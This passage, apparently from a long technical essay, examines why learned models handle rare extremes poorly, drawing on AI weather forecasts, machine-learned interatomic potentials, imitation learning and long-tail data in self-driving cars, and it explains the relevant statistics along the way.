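Zhang and colleagues think HRES does better on record-breaking weather because its equations express physical laws that still hold in unprecedented conditions. For example, someone who knows the formula for gradient-wind balance can calculate the slope of the pressure surface in a cyclone twice as strong as any on record, whereas a learned model has to infer the relationship from weaker storms.

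However, developers also fit parts of a physics-based weather model to data. HRES divides the atmosphere into cells about ten kilometres wide, and many processes in clouds and turbulence are smaller than that. Modellers represent these processes with approximate formulas and adjust some of the constants to match observations. Heat released in clouds powers a tropical cyclone, so an error in the fitted formulas can affect the storm's predicted strength even if the equations of motion are exact.

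Physics-based forecasts can also have large errors in the tail. Wessel and colleagues found that, in three-day forecasts, record heat occurred 48% more often than the European centre's physics-based forecasts predicted. The actual frequency was within about 6% of what the two AI models predicted. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based forecasts predicted too many records, and only 72% as many occurred as predicted.

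Equations are most useful when a familiar mechanism becomes stronger, because they specify how one quantity changes with another. A car's braking distance is approximately v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance, even at speeds nobody has tested. But μ comes from measurements, and a value from dry roads is badly wrong on ice. Also, no comparable equation predicts whether another driver will run a red light.

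### Physical constraints and hybrid models

One proposed remedy is to penalise a learned model during training when it breaks physical laws. Sun and colleagues note that this has shown promise in simplified systems, but that nobody has demonstrated it for gray swans in full-scale weather models. Their test gives some reason for doubt, because the models that forecast Category 5 storms well violated gradient-wind balance about as much as the models that did not.

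Hybrid models keep some of the physics-based calculation and use learned models for the rest. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports an encouraging result from a single event, the July 2023 floods in northern China. A detailed regional physics-based model took the weather at the edges of its region as input. It gave useful forecasts of 400-millimetre rainfall 3 days ahead when this input came from a conventional global model, and 8.5 days ahead when it came from Pangu-Weather, a learned model. Pangu-Weather only had to predict the large-scale weather, and the physics-based model produced the extreme rain.

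### Adding simulated extremes

Developers can give rare examples more weight in training, but this doesn't help with events that have no examples. For those, they could add simulated examples. Sun and colleagues doubt that generative AI models can supply these, because nobody has yet shown that such models produce physically realistic extremes beyond their training data. They consider physics-based simulation more promising, possibly with a fast emulator to steer it towards rare events. The simulated storms would still have to fit into realistic global weather, or a model trained on them might learn something false.

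A 2026 press release carried by Smart Cities Dive, about work at the University of Chicago and New York University, claims that "as few as five cases" of modelled extremes can substantially improve a model's predictions of gray swans. This would be a remarkable result, because five week-long storms would provide only about 140 snapshots, roughly 1% of the number deleted in the cyclone experiment. But the release names as its source a *SIAM News* article by Sun and colleagues, which summarises the cyclone experiment and contains neither this figure nor a test that could support it. The release also says that combining AI with physics-based models makes gray swans predictable. This may refer to *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), which combines an emulator with a climate model. Without a published test of the five cases, readers can't know which events they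 were, how strong they were or how much the forecasts improved.

### Training with prior knowledge of the tail

*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025) proposes a method that needs no examples of extremes but needs information about how often they occur. The user chooses a quantity that measures how extreme an outcome is, such as the highest wave in a simulation, and specifies its probability distribution. The user then trains the model to fit the available data and to produce outputs with the specified distribution. The distribution might come from theory, from measurements that lack the matching inputs, or from an assumption such as a generalised extreme value curve.

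To explain why fitting the data is not enough, they prove a theorem about training sets that contain no extremes. If extremes have probability at most δ, a random sample of size n contains none with probability at least p whenever

n ≤ ln p / ln(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.001 and p = 0.9, this covers samples of up to 105. In such a sample, the model's output distribution differs from the true one by at least

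(1 − C) × |∫ (y − ŷ) dμ|, taken over the extreme inputs.

Here y is the true output, ŷ is the model's output and μ is the distribution of inputs. The difference between the two output distributions is the average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. C is the largest possible ratio of the model's net error on ordinary inputs to its net error on extreme ones. The theorem assumes that C is below 1, so it applies to models that do worse where they have no data. It doesn't prove that every model must do worse there, since a model that happened to get the extreme inputs right would not meet the assumption.

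Chang and Sapsis tested the method on five problems with no extremes in the training data, including one that adds local detail to coarse rainfall maps, and report that it worked well. But knowing how often extremes occur does not always reveal which inputs cause them. Suppose an input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the data covers only −0.95 to 0.95. A model that produces extremes only for inputs above 0.95 has the same output distribution as one that produces the same extremes only for inputs below −0.95, so the choice between them has to depend on the data and the form of the model.

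The method is useful for exploring what conditions might produce large waves when their frequency is already known, but it can't supply that frequency. If an analyst takes the tail from a fitted extreme value curve, the results are also subject to all of that curve's uncertainty.

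## How small local errors grow in the tail

The weather models trained without strong storms failed outside the range of their training data. But a model can also be wrong about extremes by orders of magnitude when its data is good and its error at each step is small. Calculating a rare probability usually means multiplying many local predictions, which also multiplies their errors.

### Random error and bias

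In the six-link chain of escalations, a model that overestimates the probability of every link by 20% overestimates the probability of a crash by a factor of 1.2⁶, or about three. If the model instead halves the probability of every link, its estimate for a crash is 64 times too low.

Errors in random directions do much less harm than errors in the same direction, because overestimates of some links partly cancel underestimates of others. Six independent errors of about 20% combine to √6 × 20%, or about 49%. In a chain of a hundred links, independent errors of 2% combine to about 20%, while overestimating every link by 2% makes the answer about seven times too large.

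Running more trials reduces random error but not bias, which is error that leans the same way every time. If a driving model treats every driver as slightly more alert than real drivers are, it will underestimate each escalation, however many simulated miles its developer runs.

The efficiency that Cheng and Weare proved for short runs applies only to random error. In their row of 80 states, the 78 small errors changed the committor by at most about 11% because they were independent. If they had all been in the same direction, they could have changed it by a factor of about 2.5.

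### The probability of an extreme average

Large deviation theory deals with averages over many random parts that end up far from their expected value. For N independent parts, the probability that the average reaches an unusually high value a falls roughly as

P(average ≥ a) ≈ exp(−N I(a)).

The rate function I(a) measures how unlikely the value a is per part. Harald Cramér derived the exponential law in 1938, in a paper now available in English as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018).

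For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the rate function follows from a short argument. Choose any k above zero and consider the quantity exp(k × number of heads). Its mean over N tosses is (1 − p + pe^k)^N, and it is at least exp(kaN) whenever the share of heads is at least a. A positive quantity can't exceed c with a probability greater than its mean divided by c, so

P(share of heads ≥ a) ≤ exp(−N[ka − ln(1 − p + pe^k)]).

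The best bound comes from the k that makes the square bracket largest, which gives

I(a) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

This is also the correct rate for large N by Cramér's theorem, which *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (2025) explains.

Take the chance of at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. For a fair coin, I(0.6) is 0.0201, so the exponential term is exp(−20.1), or 1.8 in a billion. Someone who believes that p is 0.51 calculates a rate of 0.0163 and an exponential term of exp(−16.3), or 80 in a billion. An error of 0.01 in p has changed the answer about 45-fold. (The exact probabilities are smaller because of a factor that varies slowly with N, but they differ by a similar ratio, nearly 50.)

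The mistake would be hard to detect in ordinary data. It raises the expected number of heads in 1,000 tosses from 500 to 510, while chance alone typically moves the number by about 16. Telling the two coins apart with reasonable confidence takes around 10,000 tosses. But for the probability of at least 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the mistake would change the exponential term by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, because N multiplies the error in the rate inside the exponent.

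If the model were instead wrong by 0.01 in a random direction at each toss, its errors would mostly cancel. The probability of 600 heads would typically change by only about 13%.

A model fitted to ordinary fluctuations can also get the rate wrong. The central limit theorem approximates the share of heads by a bell curve, but *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) notes that this is accurate only for small deviations from the mean. At 60% heads, the bell curve gives an exponent of 20.0, close to the correct 20.1. At 80% heads, it gives 180 instead of 193, which overestimates the event's probability by a factor of over 300,000.

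### Energies built from local parts

Machine-learned interatomic potentials raise the same problem in systems with hundreds of atoms. A potential gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and a simulation uses it to calculate the forces that move them. Chemists can calculate the energy and forces with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, but this takes so much computing that simulations stay short. A learned potential approximates DFT's results and runs hundreds or thousands of times faster.

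The total energy is a sum of local predictions. As Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, set it out,

E = Σ Eᵢ, and the force on atom i = −∂E/∂rᵢ.

A neural network predicts each Eᵢ from the positions and chemical elements of the atoms near atom i. The force on atom i is the negative gradient of the total energy with respect to its position rᵢ. Developers train the network to match DFT energies and forces for a sample of atomic arrangements.

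Many important changes in a material are rare compared with atomic vibrations. For an ion to hop from one site in a crystal to the next, the atoms must pass through an arrangement with a higher energy than the one they started in. The hopping rate is roughly proportional to exp(−B/kT), where the barrier B is the difference between these two energies, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT is about 26 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), so an error of 60 meV in the barrier changes the rate by a factor of exp(60/26), or about ten.

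A very small error per atom can greatly change the predicted hop rate. Suppose a hop disturbs 100 atoms, and the potential underestimates the rise in each atom's energy by 0.6 meV. Together, these errors lower the predicted barrier by 60 meV and make hops ten times too frequent. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would typically add up to 6 meV and change the rate by about a quarter.

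An average error over ordinary arrangements of atoms gives almost no weight to arrangements at the top of an energy barrier. With a barrier of 500 meV at room temperature, an arrangement at the top is about four billionths as likely as one at the bottom. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes how a potential for a lithium conductor can therefore have very low average errors but get the energy at the top of the barrier to a lithium hop wrong, and so predict the wrong rate of diffusion.

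### Barriers that are too low

Deng and colleagues found such a bias in three widely used potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. They tested the potentials on 470 paths that magnesium ions can take through crystals. The average errors in the predicted energy barriers were between 300 and 490 meV, and most of the predictions were too low, whereas random errors would have centred on zero. In a separate test on 1,000 compounds, the predicted forces in high-energy arrangements were too weak in more than 90% of cases.

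They trace the bias to training data that consists mostly of atoms close to their resting positions. The learned energy rises too slowly as atoms move away from those positions. Because the error was regular, they could remove much of it by adding a single DFT calculation for a high-energy arrangement, though this depends on knowing which arrangement to add.

Newer potentials predict barriers much more accurately. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (Guo, Gui and Wang, 2026) tested potentials on 44 hops of lithium and sodium ions in battery electrodes. The average barrier error was 638 meV for M3GNet and 75–111 meV for versions of the recent potential Orb-v3. MACE's average error fell from 312 to 89 meV as its training data grew to include more arrangements far from rest.

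Guo and colleagues consider the best potentials ready for screening large numbers of battery materials. Their errors are about the size of the uncertainty in DFT itself, around 100 meV. But at room temperature 100 meV changes a rate about fiftyfold, so even a potential that matched DFT exactly could be badly wrong about how often an ion hops. In direct simulations of diffusion at 800 and 1,200 kelvin, several potentials came within a factor of two of DFT for the distance that ions spread, but at 800 kelvin a 60 meV error changes a rate only 2.4-fold. None of the potentials could reliably rank materials by the barriers inferred from these simulations.

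*FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven potentials on 154 other ion paths. Their average barrier errors ranged from about 50 to 170 meV, enough to make predicted rates wrong by factors of about 7 to 700 at room temperature. Most potentials still tended to underestimate the barriers. M3GNet's average error was about 160 meV here, a quarter of what Guo and colleagues found, so a potential's error on one group of materials may be a poor guide to its error on another.

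Amirian and colleagues also looked at how force errors were distributed across atoms. Meta's UMA potential predicted the size of the force to within 0.01 electronvolts per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) for 15% of atoms, a larger share than most of the other potentials. But it also had the largest share of errors above 5 electronvolts per ångström, 0.65%. A single error of that size can lead a simulation to atomic arrangements that would never occur in reality.

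### The most accurate potential was unstable

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues, 2026) tests whether low force errors lead to stable simulations. The researchers trained five kinds of potential on 1,000 arrangements of a 149-atom cadmium selenide crystal and measured their force errors on 2,000 others. All 3,000 came from a DFT simulation covering 7.5 trillionths of a second.

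They then ran each potential for a billionth of a second, more than a hundred times longer. A run of that length would take about 230 days with DFT. When a run became unstable, they selected atomic arrangements from it where ten versions of the potential disagreed, calculated the correct forces with DFT, and retrained the potential.

| Potential | Average force error (meV per ångström) | Arrangements added | Result |
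|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | still unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | stable |
| NequIP | 28 | none | stable |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | still unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | several rounds | failed within 40 trillionths of a second |

Allegro had half the force error of MACE and less than half that of NequIP, but only MACE and NequIP completed the run. The test covered one crystal at one temperature, and "stable" means only that the run finished without triggering checks for distorted structures or excessive forces. A stable run could still have the wrong rates. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with other materials. *E2Former-V3* (2026), which introduces a newer potential, cites several of their studies as a reason to report failed simulations alongside average errors.

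### How bad it can get in theory

Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove that small average errors alone cannot guarantee a correct simulation. For an idealised crystal in which a perfect spring holds each atom in place, they construct a learned potential whose average energy and force errors shrink exponentially as the number of atoms grows. But this potential contains a false energy well where real atoms almost never go, and a simulation that starts there stays for an exponentially long time. They also construct a potential that matches its training examples exactly but still traps simulations that start from them.

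Running the simulation longer may not help, because the learned potential can have the wrong long-run distribution. The positions of 100 atoms take 300 numbers to describe, so doubling the scale in every direction multiplies the volume of possible arrangements by 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The atoms stay out of these extra arrangements only because the arrangements have higher energy. At room temperature, an energy penalty of about 5.4 electronvolts would just balance the extra volume. If the learned penalty is smaller, the simulated atoms will eventually spend most of their time in these arrangements, even though the training data contains none of them.

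Ananth and Yue show that, under some further assumptions, the problem can remain in potentials built from local energies, where the error per atom can be tiny while the distribution becomes almost completely wrong as the system grows. These are worst cases built by hand, and they do not imply that any existing potential behaves this way. They also prove that the long-run distribution is accurate if the learned energy is close enough to the true energy everywhere, but average error on ordinary arrangements can't establish that the energy is that close everywhere.

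### When each prediction becomes the next input

A rollout is a series of predictions in which each output becomes the next input. Suppose a model adds an error e at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by g. After n steps the total error is

e(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = e(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1).

If g is 0.9, the total never exceeds ten times e. If g is 1.1, it reaches about 3,000 times e after 60 steps.

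A simulated trajectory can diverge far from the real one and still give an accurate estimate of how often an event occurs. A climate simulation soon diverges from the actual weather, but it can still produce the right number of storms if it reaches realistic states with the right probabilities. A rollout becomes unreliable for rare events when its errors carry it into states unlike the model's training data, where the next errors are likely to be larger.

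*Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials* (2025) describes a case in a solid battery electrolyte. Atoms repel each other more strongly as they get closer, but they rarely get very close, so the training data contained few examples of this. In one learned potential, the repulsion between a pair of ions began to weaken below about 1.6 ångströms. Simulated ions that came closer than that would meet less and less resistance, and could form a clump that real ions never would.

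Researchers first worked out how quickly such errors accumulate for imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a learner acts for H steps, with a penalty of at most 1 per step. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner takes a different one with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the learner's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most the order of εH², and never by more than H.

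*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case it never finds its way back and pays the full cost for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up these costs gives at most

ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2.

For a minute of driving with ten decisions a second, H is 600. A learner that makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions makes a mistake in only about 6% of such minutes, but the expected number of extra bad steps per minute can reach about 18. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples that number. A better way of copying the same recordings can't always prevent this, because on some problems, errors compound for any learner that has only the expert's recordings.

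*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which avoids the quadratic growth by training on states the learner itself reaches. In each round, the learner drives, the expert labels those states with the correct actions, and the learner trains on all the labelled states so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uHε′, according to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018). Here ε′ is the error rate of the best available policy on the states that the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. If u is 5 and ε′ is again one in 10,000, the upper bound on the expected extra cost of the 600-step drive falls from 18 to about 0.3.

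This guarantee holds only if an expert can label unfamiliar states and could recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action causes a crash, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic again. Both bounds also apply to expected cost, which only weakly constrains a tiny probability. Keeping εH² below one in a million over 600 steps would require ε below about three in a trillion.

Usman and colleagues used much the same approach when they retrained potentials on arrangements from their own simulations, with DFT as the expert. It worked for MACE but not for Allegro, so training on visited states doesn't guarantee stability within a fixed budget.

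### Rare events follow typical paths

A model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere, because rare events often happen in only a few typical ways. When a fair coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, the excess is almost always spread evenly, as if the coin had a 60% chance of heads throughout. An uneven excess is much less likely because the rate function I curves upwards. For example, 70% heads in the first half and 50% in the second has an exponential term of exp(−500 × I(0.7)), or exp(−41.1), compared with exp(−20.1) for an even spread, which makes it more than a billion times less likely.

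Suppose a learned model predicts each coin toss from the number of heads so far. To estimate the chance of 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, it has to be accurate when about 60% of the tosses so far are heads. It can be quite wrong after a run of 200 heads, because almost no sequence that reaches 600 heads contains such a run.

Chemical reactions have typical paths for a similar reason. At room temperature, ions cross the lowest barrier about 2,300 times more often than one that is 200 meV higher. An error of 50 meV in the lowest barrier changes the total rate by a factor of seven, while the same error in the higher barrier has almost no effect.

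The effect of a force error depends on its direction as well as its size. Work is force times distance moved along the force, so a force error at right angles to the motion doesn't change the energy. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, simulated lithium metal in contact with a liquid electrolyte. Two runs started with the atoms in the same positions and with the same total kinetic energy, but moving in different directions. After a quarter of a femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), the largest force error was 11.6% bigger in one run than in the other, but the errors in that run did 36.1% less work. The measurements cover only the first femtosecond of motion.

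*Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) shows that a Markov chain's long-run probabilities can be extremely sensitive to some of its transition probabilities and insensitive to others. A developer who knows which transition probabilities matter can therefore concentrate data and computing on them.

Away from the typical paths, a model must still avoid setting barriers so low that rare paths become common. If a learned potential underestimates the higher barrier by 300 meV, most simulated ions will take a path that real ions hardly ever use. Overestimating that barrier would do almost no harm. Ananth and Yue's guarantee for the long-run distribution has a similar one-sided version, which limits how far the learned energy may fall below the true energy anywhere.

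The typical path to a rare event also tends to run through unusual states. A sequence that ends with 600 heads has about 300 after 500 tosses, give or take 8. Ordinary sequences have about 250 at that point, and only one in 200,000 has 300 or more. A developer who records ordinary sequences would therefore need hundreds of thousands of them to see even a few with 300 heads by then.

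## Why training data covers rare events so poorly

A developer who records ordinary driving gets very few examples of the states that lead to a crash. People in the industry call this the "long tail", but the phrase covers two problems. One is a familiar danger that any one car seldom meets, such as a child running out from between parked cars. The other is the sheer variety of dangers, such as a sofa on the motorway or an aeroplane on the road. There may be hundreds of thousands of these, each so rare that the developer has no recording of it. Developers can stage the running child with a dummy or search their recordings for similar cases, but they can't do either for dangers nobody has thought of.

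### A known danger that seldom happens

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why a neural network has trouble learning about even one known danger if it is rare enough. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the computer draws n examples and calculates each one's gradient, Y, which is the change in the parameters that would most improve the result on that example. It then adjusts the parameters in the direction of the average gradient.

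Let B be 1 for a safety-critical example and 0 for an ordinary one, and let critical examples have probability p. Liu and Feng write p as 10^−r and call r the rarity. They compare the usual average with one that sets the gradient of every ordinary example to zero, under two conditions:

E[Y(1 − B)] = 0 and E[Y²B] = p E[Y²],

where E is the average over all possible data. The first condition means that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the average gradient. The second means that their gradients are nevertheless as large, on average, as those of critical examples (in squared size).

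By the first condition, both estimates have the same expected value, μ. The variance per example of the critical-only estimate is

E[Y²B] − μ² = p E[Y²] − μ² ≤ p(E[Y²] − μ²),

and the last bracket is the variance of the usual estimate. The usual estimate therefore has a variance at least 1/p, or 10^r, times larger. If one example in a million is critical, its typical error is at least a thousand times larger.

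All of that extra variance is noise from ordinary data. Suppose every critical example pushes a parameter up by one unit, while each ordinary example pushes it up or down by one unit at random. If p is one in a million, estimating the average push to within 10% takes about 10¹⁴ examples. Ignoring the ordinary examples' pushes reduces this to 10⁸, the number the counting formula gives for any one-in-a-million event. The developer still has to find a hundred critical examples among those 10⁸.

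### Is ordinary driving really uninformative?

The first condition is false for an untrained network, because ordinary driving contains plenty of information that helps to avoid crashes, such as how quickly a car stops and what a cyclist looks like at dusk. A network trained only on emergencies would miss most of this, and might treat every parked van as if a child were about to run out from behind it. The condition becomes more realistic later in training, once the network drives well in ordinary traffic and has little left to learn from it.

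However, Liu and Feng defend their second condition mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random and gradients should be about equally large for both kinds of example. As the network gets better at ordinary driving, its gradients on ordinary examples would normally shrink. The second condition is therefore most plausible at the start of training and the first at the end, so the full factor of 10^r may never apply to a network that learns to drive from recordings.

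Liu and Feng reply that the conditions mainly simplify the mathematics. They argue that the variance still rises steeply with rarity if ordinary data contributes a little to the average gradient but far less than critical data. Their own example is also more favourable to their argument than learning to drive. They use dense reinforcement learning to train simulated traffic to behave dangerously in order to test a car, and quiet moments contain very little information about how to behave dangerously.

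In their 2022 preprint, they add that the critical examples should include near misses as well as crashes, because a network also needs examples of successful avoidance. This makes the problem less severe. If there are a hundred near misses for every crash, counting them as critical lowers the factor about a hundredfold.

According to Liu and Feng, ordinary driving examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. Standard methods, such as showing the model rare examples more often, usually work only for ratios below a thousand to one, they say. Liu and Feng's source for the first figure is a study of how many test miles it takes to demonstrate a car's reliability, so the figure may better describe how rare crashes are than what a labelled data set contains.

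### Better cars produce fewer lessons

Liu and Feng also point out that safety improvements make further learning harder. A car that fails once in 10,000 miles will fail about 1,000 times in 10 million miles of driving. If it improves to one failure in a million miles, the same distance yields about ten. Each tenfold improvement means driving ten times as many miles to collect the same number of failures. If noise from ordinary driving dominates, as in the example of random pushes, estimating the gradient equally well takes a hundred times as many miles.

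This applies to methods that learn from a car's own mistakes. Recordings of human drivers, by contrast, contain the same number of icy bends however good the model becomes. But a good model will already handle the common situations in those recordings, so its remaining errors will mostly be in situations with few examples.

### Many dangers that each seldom happen

Liu and Feng think it doesn't matter whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail, because rarity alone causes the variance. This is true for a single known danger. If it occurs with probability p per mile, the chance that n miles of recordings contain no example is about e^(−np), which falls quickly once n passes 1/p. But when there are many kinds of danger, the shape of the tail determines how much collecting more data helps.

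Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared the missing mass. It might seem impossible to estimate the probability of things nobody has seen, but there is a simple way to do it, the Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/n.

To see why it works, let kind i have probability pᵢ. After n independent observations, the expected missing mass is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second sum by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations, which is almost the same as after n.

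If a fleet records 10,000 odd encounters and 1,500 of them are the only one of their kind, the next odd encounter has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely the encounters are sorted, since "animal on the road" is a much broader kind than "ostrich on the road". It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds are.

Now suppose that the i-th commonest situation has a probability proportional to i^−a, with a greater than 1. After n observations, most kinds with a probability above 1/n will have appeared and most rarer ones will not. The boundary lies at the kind k for which k^−a is proportional to 1/n, so k grows as n^(1/a). The missing mass is the total probability beyond k, which is proportional to k^(1 − a). Substituting for k gives

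missing mass ∝ n^−(1 − 1/a).

| a | Missing mass falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^−0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^−0.33 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | n^−0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.1 | n^−0.09 | about 2,000 times | 100 billion times |

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network may have to memorise single examples to be accurate on long-tailed data, because the training set may contain only one example of a rare kind. But a single odd example may also be a labelling mistake, which the network would then memorise.

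### A billion test miles

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer, made the same argument with numbers in a talk at a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018). He considered a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the tests will include each kind about ten times, and with luck the developer can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the tests will include only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

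The developer can distinguish the two cases with the Good–Turing estimate, but not with the average distance between surprises, which is the same in both. Both test programmes would record about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would be the only one of its kind, so the estimated missing mass would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%.

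Koopman's argument shows what a heavy tail would do, but not that driving has one, and his slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) likewise warns only that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety simply by driving, failing and fixing. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further and claims that iterative improvement can't handle long tails. In principle it can, since the missing mass in the table never stops falling. But at a = 1.25, a developer who has driven a billion miles would need 100 trillion miles, about 30 years of all the driving in the United States, to reduce the missing mass tenfold.

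That calculation assumes that seeing a problem once is enough to fix it. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts this for networks that go directly from camera images to driving decisions. He cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that when such a network learns a bad behaviour, it can be hard to find the training data that will change it.

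### What more driving data has achieved

Several companies have measured how driving models improve with scale, and the largest of these studies is from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven. The prediction loss fell as a power law in training compute. The optimal model size and amount of data also grew as powers of compute, with the exponent for model size about 1.5 times the exponent for data.

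With more computation, the models also failed less often in simulated driving, but Baniodeh and colleagues say the range they tested is too small to establish a power law. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the failure rate includes cars that waited too long at a junction as well as cars that crashed.

Even this data set contains hardly any of the worst events. It covers 5.6 million miles, and at the average American death rate, that distance has about a 6% chance of including a fatal crash. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) used up to 8,192 hours of recordings, most of them uneventful: 91.8% was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), each doubling of the data in that study brought a roughly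 similar improvement.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the exponent for data directly. They trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations, about 30,000 hours at the most. The average distance between the predicted and actual path fell as

error ∝ (number of demonstrations)^−0.188,

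so halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. This is close to the 32 times in the table for a = 1.25, but the match is no evidence that driving has that tail. Zheng and colleagues measured an average distance, to which common situations contribute most, and the missing mass is a probability.

Simulations by Zheng and colleagues suggest that the average distance is a poor guide to safety. When the models controlled a simulated car, safety scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and did not follow the power law. The researchers suspect that small improvements in the predicted path eventually stop affecting safety in most situations, so they next studied what the data contained instead of how much there was.

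### Mobileye's forty orders of magnitude

In *Driving The Long Tail* (May 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of Mobileye's leaders, use scaling laws to argue that collecting more data is far too slow a way to make cars safe. They put typical scaling exponents below 0.1, based on their reading of results for language models. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes (10⁴)¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times as much data.

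The arithmetic is correct, but the result is very sensitive to the exponent. With the exponent of 0.188 that Zheng and colleagues measured for driving, the same reduction takes about 10²¹ times as much data. It is still impossible to collect that much, so more data alone would not achieve the reduction.

A more serious objection is that the loss doesn't measure how often the car fails. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a power law plus a constant fit their results much better than a power law alone. One possible reason is that nobody can perfectly predict whether another driver will change lanes. If so, the loss will never fall to a millionth, but the car could still be safe, because it doesn't need to predict every harmless choice. It could also predict most choices well and still be unsafe.

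In a companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive a small exponent from a simple model. In this model, a rare situation has probability p and one correct response. It appears about pT times in T training examples, and each time it pushes the network's parameters in the same useful direction. A common situation has two equally good responses, and drivers choose between them at random. These examples keep pushing the parameters back and forth even after the network has learned that both are valid.

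Random pushes grow only as √T, and in a space of d dimensions about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that the rare situation needs. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

pT/√(T/d) = p√(Td),

and it reaches 1 when T = 1/(dp²). Rare situations become learnable once p exceeds about 1/√(Td), whereas they appear in the data once p exceeds about 1/T. With a threshold that falls only as the square root of T, the exponent from the missing-mass calculation is halved, to (1 − 1/a)/2. At a = 1.25 it is 0.1, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 32.

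Unlike Liu and Feng's theorem, this gives a reason for ordinary driving to remain noisy late in training. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overstate the result when they call it an information-theoretic limit. In their model, each rare situation looks exactly the same every time it occurs and has the same correct response. A program that just stored each example would respond correctly from the second occurrence onwards, and its error would fall with the full exponent of 0.2. The slower rate comes from training a particular small network on randomly drawn examples. They conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper networks would do even worse.

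Mobileye also has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have argued against training driving systems end to end since at least *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), which describes cases where this requires exponentially more examples than training separate components. Their new posts promote Meteor, an in-house tool that looks for failures with a common cause. It might detect, for example, that a model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, generates artificial ones if there are too few, checks that the model does worse on them, and adds them to the training data.

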